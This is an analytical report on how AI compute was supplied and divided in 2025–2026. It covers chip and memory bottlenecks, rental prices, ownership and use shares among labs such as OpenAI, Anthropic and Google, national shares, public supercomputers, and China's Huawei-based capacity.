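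Some recent deals fit this account. Patel says that SpaceX rented compute to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million per megawatt, two or three times the usual price. In March he said that AI labs had agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour for H100s, which cost their owners about $1.40 an hour over five years.

The $50 million figure needs more caution, because elsewhere in the same interview Patel gives $30–40 million as the current level and also mentions more than $60 million. The figure also seems to cover only the chips used to serve customers. In March he put Anthropic's revenue at $20 billion a year and its compute at roughly 2 to 2.5 gigawatts, which is $8–10 million per megawatt across the whole fleet. If 40% of the chips served customers, as Patel says is typical for a leading lab, revenue was $20–25 million per megawatt of those chips. Patel also sells data, so he has a commercial reason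 to keep some numbers private. He replied "Buy my data" when the interviewer asked how much compute Google would have by the end of 2027.

Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be taking half of all new compute by the end of 2027. He thinks they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get 70% of it in 2028, because so many other companies can profit at the current price. They might not be able to afford that. Their revenue per megawatt depends on having better models than anyone else, and could fall if regulators or safety concerns stopped them from releasing their best ones.

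Bidding also affects less of the market than these prices suggest. Patel expects most compute to sell for under $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027, since customers usually agree a price before construction starts. The very high prices are for capacity already built but not yet promised to a customer.

### Electricity, sites and long contracts

Akimitsu, citing a 2024 study, reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from under two years in 2008. New transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028.

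Local limits can be tighter than national ones. Marciniak cites Ireland, where the regulator adopted a new policy on connecting data centres, and London, where competition for grid capacity has delayed new housing. Ohio introduced special electricity tariffs so that data centres bear more of the cost and risk of new infrastructure.

Patel argues that companies can get around most of this by generating power on site. They can use gas turbines, ship engines, fuel cells or solar panels with batteries, and SemiAnalysis counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment alone. On-site power usually costs more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. He estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100 only from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

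This is a good reason to think electricity won't put a hard ceiling on compute, at least for companies with money, but it doesn't help much with construction delays or local opposition. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, needed around 5,000 workers, and electricians are already in short supply. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October 2026 because other companies were late delivering capacity. By the summer, Patel himself was more worried about politics, and mentioned restrictions on data centres in New York, Texas and Ohio.

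Even after a site is running, other customers may have booked its compute for years, leaving none for a newcomer. OpenAI rents most of its compute on five-year contracts. CoreWeave, one of the larger specialist AI cloud companies, has over 98% of its compute on contracts of more than three years. Customers who signed early also keep their old prices when the market rises. A developer renting an H100 at $2 an hour pays a sixth less than one that has to sign at $2.40.

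### Will high prices end the shortage?

High prices usually end a shortage by making it profitable to produce more. Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted both interviews, applied this argument to chips in the summer interview. About $6 billion of factory and equipment can produce a gigawatt of chips every year. Over five years, the first year's chips earn revenue for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years. At $100 billion per gigawatt-year, the revenue would be $1.5 trillion. Even if other costs took half of that, the rest would be over 100 times the cost of the factory and equipment. With so much money at stake, he argued, somebody would surely find a way to make more of whatever is scarce.

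That calculation exaggerates the incentive, because the factory is a small part of the total cost. Five gigawatts of finished compute cost another $250 billion. Revenue of $100 billion per gigawatt is also far more than Dylan Patel says Anthropic has earned so far, and only about 40% of a leading lab's chips serve customers. If 40% of the same 15 gigawatt-years serve customers and each of those earns $50 billion, revenue is $300 billion, compared with $256 billion of investment. Most of the chips would have years of use left, so it might still be a good investment, but a supplier who remembers the last slump has some reason to hesitate.

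Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building new factories. They started again when AI pushed prices up, but a new factory takes about two years to build, so Patel expects little relief from the shortage before late 2027 or 2028. Amazon, by contrast, has built a data centre in as little as eight months.

Lithography may be slower still. Each EUV machine needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors, and small defects can make a mirror useless. Zeiss, a German company, makes the mirrors, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work. ASML's supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies, many of which also underestimate demand. OpenAI and Anthropic know how much compute they want, but Nvidia plans for somewhat less, and its suppliers often plan for even less.

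When compute is expensive, the extra money may not reach the company that needs to expand. ASML has raised the price of its machines only about as fast as it has improved them, according to Patel, although its customers could easily pay more. As Akimitsu explains, if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%. For ASML's EUV machines, θ is at most $1.2 billion ÷ $50 billion = 2.4%, and much lower in practice because the machines last for many years. Doubling their price would barely affect the cost of compute, but would give ASML and its suppliers a much stronger reason to expand.

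ASML and its mirror supplier, Zeiss, have started to respond to the shortage. According to Patel, Zeiss didn't expect early in 2026 to need mirrors for 100 machines a year, but by the summer it was planning for that many by the end of the decade. *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Zeiss was expanding production in Germany. In October, ASML said it was looking for ways to increase capacity by more than the 30% already planned for 2028. It still expected its planned output for both 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

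Chipmakers could also make AI chips in older factories, which need less EUV or none. Nvidia's B100 is five to six times as fast on 16-bit numbers as the A100, a chip from 2020. But the B100 joins two processors in one package, so each is only about three times as fast, which suggests that using older factories would carry a modest speed penalty. Spreading a large model over more, weaker chips also wastes time on communication between them. Patel thinks older factories are a possible last resort if compute becomes valuable enough.

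The shortage could end, but probably not before 2028. Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029. Annual additions would roughly triple in three years, which would be enough if demand grew more slowly. Leaders would then lose most of the advantage they get from outbidding others, because anyone who could pay the cost of production could get chips. But they would still have more customers across whom to spread development costs, and lenders would still prefer them.

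### Forces that spread compute

Google and Amazon design their own chips, and OpenAI is starting to do the same. This gives buyers an alternative to Nvidia, whose profit margin is above 70%. If Nvidia's share of AI chips fell from 86% to 60% and two rivals had 20% each, the concentration index for that step would drop to 4,400. But the new chips would still need TSMC's factories and memory from the same three companies, and so far mostly very large companies can afford to design them.

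Smaller cloud companies spread the ownership of chips more widely. SemiAnalysis tests more than 40 cloud providers, most of them far smaller than Amazon or Microsoft. In the March interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Nvidia deliberately supplies many small providers so that no single customer controls all the compute. Dylan Patel has also named Nvidia as one of the chip companies that could help pay for new data centres. Neither says how much difference Nvidia's help makes. That help may do little to spread the use of compute, since OpenAI is a major customer of CoreWeave and also rents from newer companies such as Nscale.

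Open-weight models help small companies stay in the market. According to Patel, anyone who can rent a rack of recent chips can download a model such as Moonshot's Kimi, sell access to it and earn more than the chips cost, at least at today's prices. The profit doesn't pay for frontier research, but it means the leaders have to outbid many small businesses for chips.

Developers that fall behind can also rent out their chips, as SpaceX does and as Meta could. Both built data centres without first finding a customer, so they can compare what they earn from their own models with what a competitor would pay for the compute. Renting lets a developer with a strong model and too few chips grow faster than it could by building its own data centres. It also moves compute from weaker developers to stronger ones, so the deals that make Anthropic less dependent on Amazon and Google leave fewer chips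 for anyone trying to catch up with it.

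## How compute is divided among companies

At the end of 2025, Google owned more AI compute than any other company. OpenAI probably used more than any other AI developer, though it owned hardly any. Both the ranking of companies and the apparent concentration of compute therefore depend on whether one counts owners or users.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five US hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and three quarters of Google's capacity came from TPUs it designs.

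Nobody publishes a list of who owns which chips, so Epoch AI has to estimate ownership. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies, then checks the result against their capital spending. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and 9% each to Amazon and Google.

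Big customers also pay less per chip. If they make up a share h of sales and get a discount d, they get (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times the average number of chips per dollar. With h at 50% and d at 10%, they get about 6% more chips per dollar than average.

For the cloud company CoreWeave, Epoch AI instead estimates the number of chips from the company's disclosed power capacity. That number implies revenue of about $4.9 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion, so the estimate is probably close.

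Epoch AI doesn't calculate a concentration index, but its figures are good enough for a rough one. The shares below assume a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents:

| Owner, end of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
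| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |

These add up to about 1,250. Chinese companies own another 5%, and the remaining 17% belongs to owners that Epoch AI can't break down. Even if one company held all the Chinese-owned chips and four companies the size of CoreWeave held the remaining 17%, the index would only reach about 1,350.

That is below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market and far below the index of at least 7,396 for AI chip production. A developer can approach several large owners to rent compute, although those owners all depend on the same few manufacturers.

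### Who uses them

Epoch AI published its first full set of estimates of how much compute AI developers use in September 2026. The estimates cover five American developers, and "use" means the capacity available to each for research, training and inference, including chips that sit idle some of the time. For Meta, the developer is its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The 2024 figures come from the accompanying documentation.

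| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5.7-fold |
| Meta | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.0-fold |

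The documentation now lists a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI in 2025, 635,000. The five companies' combined stock grew 4.2-fold, from about 1.5 million H100-equivalents to 6.1 million, while the world's stock tripled.

OpenAI's power capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in two years. This growth is the best documented because no other frontier developer has disclosed its capacity over several years. SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because most of its chips are in two data centres that SpaceX has described in detail.

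Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic rests on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Because that figure comes from a competitor, Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of the power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less compute per watt than the rest of the fleet. On that assumption, the fleet averages 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

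Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure. In 2025 it paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing, 42% of OpenAI's bill, but according to the memo it had 74% of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and Trainium chips are cheaper, which could explain the gap. The two Amazon campuses that probably serve Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents between them. Adding Anthropic's other Nvidia and Google chips is consistent with a total of over a million.

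### Why Google's and Meta's figures are so uncertain

Outsiders have a fair idea of how many chips Google and Meta own, but not how many go to their AI labs. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI multiplies three numbers:

4.98 million owned × 69% running × 46% for DeepMind = 1.58 million

The 46% estimate for DeepMind's share of Google's AI compute is mostly judgement. Google's finance chief has said that about half of that compute goes to Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that 35% of the Cloud half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half, which also has to supply advertising, search, maps and translation. The average of the two is 46%, but Epoch AI thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. That range alone would put DeepMind's total between 1.1 million and 2.3 million.

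The available evidence is somewhat inconsistent. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of Google's compute went to DeepMind's training, presumably including research. If half also goes to Cloud, only 10% is left for running Gemini for consumers and for all of Google's other internal uses, which is hard to believe.

Meta has the same problem with its recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. These are now large transformers, and they help bring in over $200 billion of advertising revenue a year. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's lab gets about 52% of the company's running chips, with a range of 33% to 81%, and calls this "pretty rough". Meta started renting capacity from cloud companies in late 2025, but probably little of it was running by the end of the year.

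OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals aren't strictly comparable either. Anthropic's includes the chips that Amazon and Google use to serve Claude to their own cloud customers, roughly a tenth of the total, because Anthropic pays for them. OpenAI's probably excludes the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. The case for excluding those chips grew stronger in April 2026, when OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue from them.

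### Where the rest of the compute went

The five developers probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In the September estimates, manufacturers had shipped about 20 million H100-equivalents. Assuming installation took three months, about 16 million of these were running, and the five developers used 38% of them.

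If installation took six months, only 12 million were running, and 6.1 million is 51% of that. But a longer delay would also leave Google and Meta with fewer working chips, and reducing their labs' totals to match lowers the share to about 47%.

Compute looks much less concentrated by user than by owner. With 16 million chips running, the five developers contribute about 325 points to the concentration index. Nobody has a breakdown of the users behind the other 62%, but if none of them was bigger than OpenAI, those users could add at most about 675 points, bringing the total to about 1,000.

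Some of that 62% went to recommender systems and other products at Google and Meta. Epoch AI also lists smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics, but it doesn't estimate how much each used. A large part of the world's AI compute therefore contributed little to building frontier models, though frontier developers could use most of the same chips if they paid enough.

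### Renting from a rival

At most of the largest data centres, the owner isn't the only user, or isn't a user at all. In mid-2026 Epoch AI projected these capacities for five of them:

| Data centre | H100-equivalents | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million (July 2026) | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million (October) | Meta | Meta |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million (November) | Oracle | OpenAI |
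| New Carlisle | 820,000 (June) | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 (June) | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

OpenAI rents compute in Abilene from Oracle, which doesn't build frontier models. But in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent compute from a direct competitor, SpaceX. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the company was training its own next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2.

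SpaceX had practical reasons to rent out Colossus 1. It had delays sending data between Colossus 1 and its other data centres, and the chips didn't match, according to Bloomberg reporting covered in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Chips that are awkward for one company's training runs can still be very useful to a customer that needs more inference.

The terms changed a lot within five months. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared what each company told investors:

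| | June 2026 (SpaceX) | October 2026 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity |
| Total | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| When either side can first give 90 days' notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |

Either company could therefore end the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. Elon Musk said SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if the agreements ended, it could use the chips for its own models, or the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers".

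Losing SpaceX's compute would hurt Anthropic badly. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $37 billion a year. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the total for Anthropic's longer-term suppliers, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, at about $46 billion in the year to September 2027. SpaceX charges two or three times the usual price per megawatt, so it would supply perhaps 20–30% of Anthropic's compute, less than its share of the bill. Much of the capacity that could replace it depends on other companies getting finance or permits, and most of that won't arrive until after September 2027.

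Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

But SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. While chips are scarce, SpaceX could probably replace Anthropic quickly, so the right to end the contract gives SpaceX more bargaining power than it gives Anthropic. If chips became plentiful, Anthropic could use the same right to demand a lower price.

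Google, the largest owner of chips, also rents some. It agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. SpaceX's rental deals have reduced the compute it keeps for itself. It had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and Colossus 1 and the Google deal take up roughly 560,000 of them, not counting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027, which would allow SpaceX to keep more for itself.

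### When the supplier is also an investor

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through loans that convert into non-voting shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its influence over Anthropic therefore comes mainly from supplying the chips. Amazon would also lose money if Anthropic failed, which gives it a reason to keep supplying them.

Google's position is more awkward, because it supplies Anthropic while Google DeepMind competes with it. Anthropic's draft share prospectus listed a possible $750 billion of spending, including $111 billion with Google Cloud, $110 billion with Amazon and at least $160 billion on Google-designed chips bought through the manufacturer Broadcom (Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill*). More than a third of the total would go on Google's cloud or chips it designed. Buying through Broadcom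 makes Anthropic less dependent on Google's data centres, but it still needs Google's chips.

It isn't always clear who owns those chips, either. Epoch AI expected in April that Anthropic would buy many TPUs itself in 2026. But a separate financing company has since bought some of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

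Anthropic's accounts show that it owns little of the compute it uses. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet. Counting compute by user shows what Anthropic can train and run now, but a count by owner is needed to see who could take that capacity away when a contract ends.

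### Will two developers end up with most of it?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Dylan Patel expects them to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI offers a simple illustration of how fast their share could grow. If it starts at s, and their compute grows g-fold a year while the world's grows w-fold, then after t years it is:

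s × (g/w)^t

With s = 20%, g = 4 and w = 3, the two companies' share doubles in about two and a half years, passes half in early 2029 and reaches roughly 80% after five years. From then on, they couldn't grow much faster than the world's total supply. Keeping up fourfold growth would require the whole industry's capital spending to more than double every year. From $1 trillion in 2027, doubling alone would take it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster.

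The date is very sensitive to small changes in the growth rates. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the two companies would pass half at the end of 2027. If their growth slowed to 3.5-fold a year while the world's stayed at threefold, they would pass half in late 2031.

Patel instead starts from the supply of new compute. He expects the world to add 30, 50 and 70 gigawatts in 2026, 2027 and 2028, which would bring the total to just over 200. OpenAI and Anthropic began 2026 with almost 4 gigawatts between them, and he expects each to end the year with more than 5. Their combined increase would be about 30% of the new compute added that year, and contracts they have already signed should bring them 40–50% of what is added in 2027.

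The result then depends on how much of the new compute they get in 2028. Patel says new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If each gigawatt added from 2026 onwards is worth four older ones, his figures imply:

| Share of 2028's new compute | Combined gigawatts, end of 2028 | Share of world gigawatts | Share of world computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | 35% | 42% |
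| 70% | 85 | 42% | 50% |
| 80% | 92 | 46% | 54% |

(This takes 45% as their share in 2027. Patel's total also implies about 50 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's count implies about 20. Using 20 raises the last column by only two or three points.)

The forecast requires the two companies to get about 70% of everything built in 2028. Patel himself says that 70–80% "may be a little difficult", given the prices they would have to pay. If their power capacity tripled every year from 12 gigawatts at the end of 2026, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, they would need to add 72 gigawatts in 2028, more than Patel expects the whole world to add.

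The two accounts therefore differ mainly in their assumptions. Epoch AI extends recent growth rates to find when they become impossible to sustain, without modelling prices. Patel assumes that supply grows more slowly and that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep outbidding others for it. On his numbers, the two companies would have a combined share of about 35% at the end of 2027. AI 2027 made a similar forecast in 2025, projecting that each of the two or three largest developers would have 15–20%.

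The largest owners may not want to rent out that much. At the end of 2025, Meta's chips and the half of Google's chips that doesn't serve its cloud business made up about 24% of the world total. Patel expects China to get just under 10% of new compute. If those proportions hold in 2028, about two thirds of the new compute will be left for everyone else, so OpenAI and Anthropic could reach 70% only if Google or Meta gave up compute they now keep for their own products and models.

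## How compute is divided among countries and governments

Most of the largest owners of AI chips are American, so compute looks far more concentrated by country than by company. But the US government doesn't own Google's chips or decide what they run. A government can have three different things:

- computers of its own, which it pays for and whose time it can give to whomever it likes;
- legal authority over data centres on its territory, and over companies based there even when their chips are abroad;
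- control over supplies that other countries need, such as chipmaking machines, memory or metals.

A country can host AI compute, own it, supply the technology behind it or have legal authority over it, and having one of these doesn't mean having the others. The Netherlands and Taiwan host only a small part of the world's AI compute, but everyone else depends on the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC. The US government owns very little frontier compute but has a lot of legal authority over it.

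*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used that authority in June 2026 to tell Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

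The *Compute Forecast* from the scenario project Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent that hosted a meaningful share of the world's compute. That is plausible as a bargaining point, but it wouldn't have kept the models running that June, because Anthropic would have had to obey American law even if its servers had been in France.

### National shares

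Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can track them through customs records. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026).

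Other ways of counting give different results:

| Basis of the count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips ended up, 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Who owned them, end of 2025 | At least 78% | Just over 5% |
| Location of known AI supercomputers, April 2025 | About 75% | About 15% |

The American figure in the second row includes CoreWeave and xAI as well as the five hyperscalers. The third row comes from *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025).

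When a company puts chips abroad, they are located in one country and owned in another. If Microsoft runs a data centre in Malaysia, the chips count as Malaysian by location and American by owner. If a Chinese company rents those chips, neither method counts them as Chinese.

Epoch AI's count of owners probably misses most chips smuggled into China, because it starts from sales to Chinese customers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding those would raise China's share from 5% to about 8%.

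Outsiders can count only the sites they find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Federal Reserve staff (2026) use Epoch AI's data on clusters and treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

A country's share of compute also depends on the unit used. Europe 2031 puts China's share at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese hardware does less work per watt. Counting chips similarly overstates China's share. It has about 18% of the chips but 10% of the compute, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

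Woodward and Rogoyski, citing an index by the Center for a New American Security, write that the United States and China control about 90% of the compute used to develop and run frontier systems. The figure from the count of known supercomputers is also about 90%, but the figure from customs records is only 82%. American companies own some of the chips in other countries, so the share the two countries control should be higher than the share they host. Their combined share seems to be between 80% and 90%, with the United States holding most of it.

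That leaves roughly 18% of chips located in other countries. Europe 2031 assumes about 5% for Europe, so perhaps 13% is in the Gulf, Japan, South-East Asia and elsewhere. Treating each country as a single holder gives a concentration index of about 5,300, four times the index for companies.

### What governments own

Governments and universities once ran most of the large AI machines, but that changed quickly, according to Epoch AI's database of over 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers. Researchers compiled it from public information on systems from 2019 to 2025. They included any system that used AI chips and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the leading system's performance.

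Companies' share of total computing performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public systems. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance grows about eightfold in six years.

The database covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance. Governments tend to announce their supercomputers, while companies often keep quiet about theirs, so the public sector's true share is probably smaller than it appears in the database.

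The leading public machines of 2025 look small beside a private site:

| Machine | Paid for by | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, California | US government | About 44,000 | 4% |
| JUPITER, Jülich | EU and Germany | About 24,000 | 2% |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | British government | About 5,400 | 0.5% |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (July 2026) | SpaceXAI | 1.1 million | 100% |

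H100-equivalents are a fair way to compare supercomputers like El Capitan for training language models, but they understate what these machines can do for physics, which often needs 64-bit numbers. El Capitan is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced plans to build a larger machine, Solstice, with Nvidia and Oracle. It would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, giving it less than a quarter of the capacity Colossus 2 had in July 2026.

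### Europe's gigafactories

EuroHPC, the EU's existing programme for public supercomputers, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021–2027, according to Bianchini and colleagues. That is about €1 billion a year, while Google alone plans to spend around $200 billion in 2026.

The EU plans to build "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres funded jointly by public and private money. The original plan, from early 2025, was for four or five, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that Europe planned seven, for about €30 billion.

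The €30 billion announced is about $35 billion at $1.17 to the euro. At Patel's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, it would buy 0.7 gigawatts, or about 840,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are GB200s. All seven sites together would then have less compute than Colossus 2 had in July 2026, though newer chips would raise the total. Seven sites with 100,000 GB200s each would need about 1.5 gigawatts, which would cost roughly twice the amount announced.

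Most of Europe's growth will therefore have to come from private projects. Europe 2031 adds up existing and announced data centres and gets about 2 gigawatts for the end of 2026 and almost 21 for 2031. France accounts for 37% of the 2031 total. Some of the announced projects will never open, and other projects haven't been announced yet. Even if Europe reaches 21 gigawatts, its share of the world total will be only slightly above 5%, about what it is now, because other regions are building too.

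The project also describes a more ambitious scenario in which Europe holds 15% in 2031. Europe would need about 56 gigawatts, 35 more than in the default forecast. At Patel's price, the extra capacity would cost about $1.75 trillion.

### What academic researchers can use

A university researcher usually has a few chips in the department and can apply for time on a public machine. Eight H100s running for nine months, at the 40% efficiency assumed throughout, perform 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, larger than most of Anthropic's 2026 runs, takes about 1,300 times as much.

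A research group with sole use of a public supercomputer could repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in about 17 days on Isambard-AI, or finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in four months on JUPITER. But many groups share these machines, and none is likely to get all of one for that long.

As Marciniak points out, researchers without industrial-scale compute can still study efficient methods, small models and applications. But they may not be able to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems. Open-weight models help, because running and examining a model takes much less compute than training it.

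Most academic AI work runs on small machines. Bianchini and colleagues searched the acknowledgements of more than five million AI papers for mentions of supercomputers. About 1% of AI papers in 2024 mentioned one, though the keyword search catches only 62–70% of actual cases.

Papers that used both AI and a supercomputer were unusually original. They had a predicted 16% chance of introducing a term that later papers reused, compared with 7–8% for papers that used only one of the two and 5% for papers that used neither. This doesn't prove that more compute would make other researchers more original, since supercomputer time may go to the strongest groups.

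### China's chips and data centres

China is the best example of a country with plenty of engineers, money and electricity but too few chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI used.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The site reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, matching the largest known American site two years earlier. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months.

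These figures are estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and reports about chips and racks, so they could be far off. Even an error of a factor of two would leave the site at 14% of Colossus 2.

Slower chips also make Horinger less energy-efficient. It uses about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as a GB200. China probably has enough electricity for this, but it can't easily supply more chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

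Limited memory is a large part of why Huawei produces less compute than Nvidia. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Huawei's total compute output would therefore be about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei added smuggled memory equal to ten times its domestic supply, its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's.

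A site like Horinger is nevertheless big enough to train a good model. If Huawei's chips reached the efficiency assumed for H100s, 81,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks, or ten weeks at half that efficiency. But China lacks the capacity to do many such runs and their supporting experiments while also serving customers.

### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

Chinese chips are easier to use for inference than for training. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that most of DeepSeek's output still ran on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. By December 2026 the situation had changed, at least for inference. DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

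Software is one reason training is harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, buggy and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, and will otherwise use Chinese ones at a higher cost.

Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. The claim is arithmetically possible. If the model used 40 billion weights per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, training would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If each chip did a quarter of an H100's useful work, the run would take about 11 days. The difficulty is keeping 50,000 chips working together without constant failures, and this calculation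 can't establish whether Meituan managed that.

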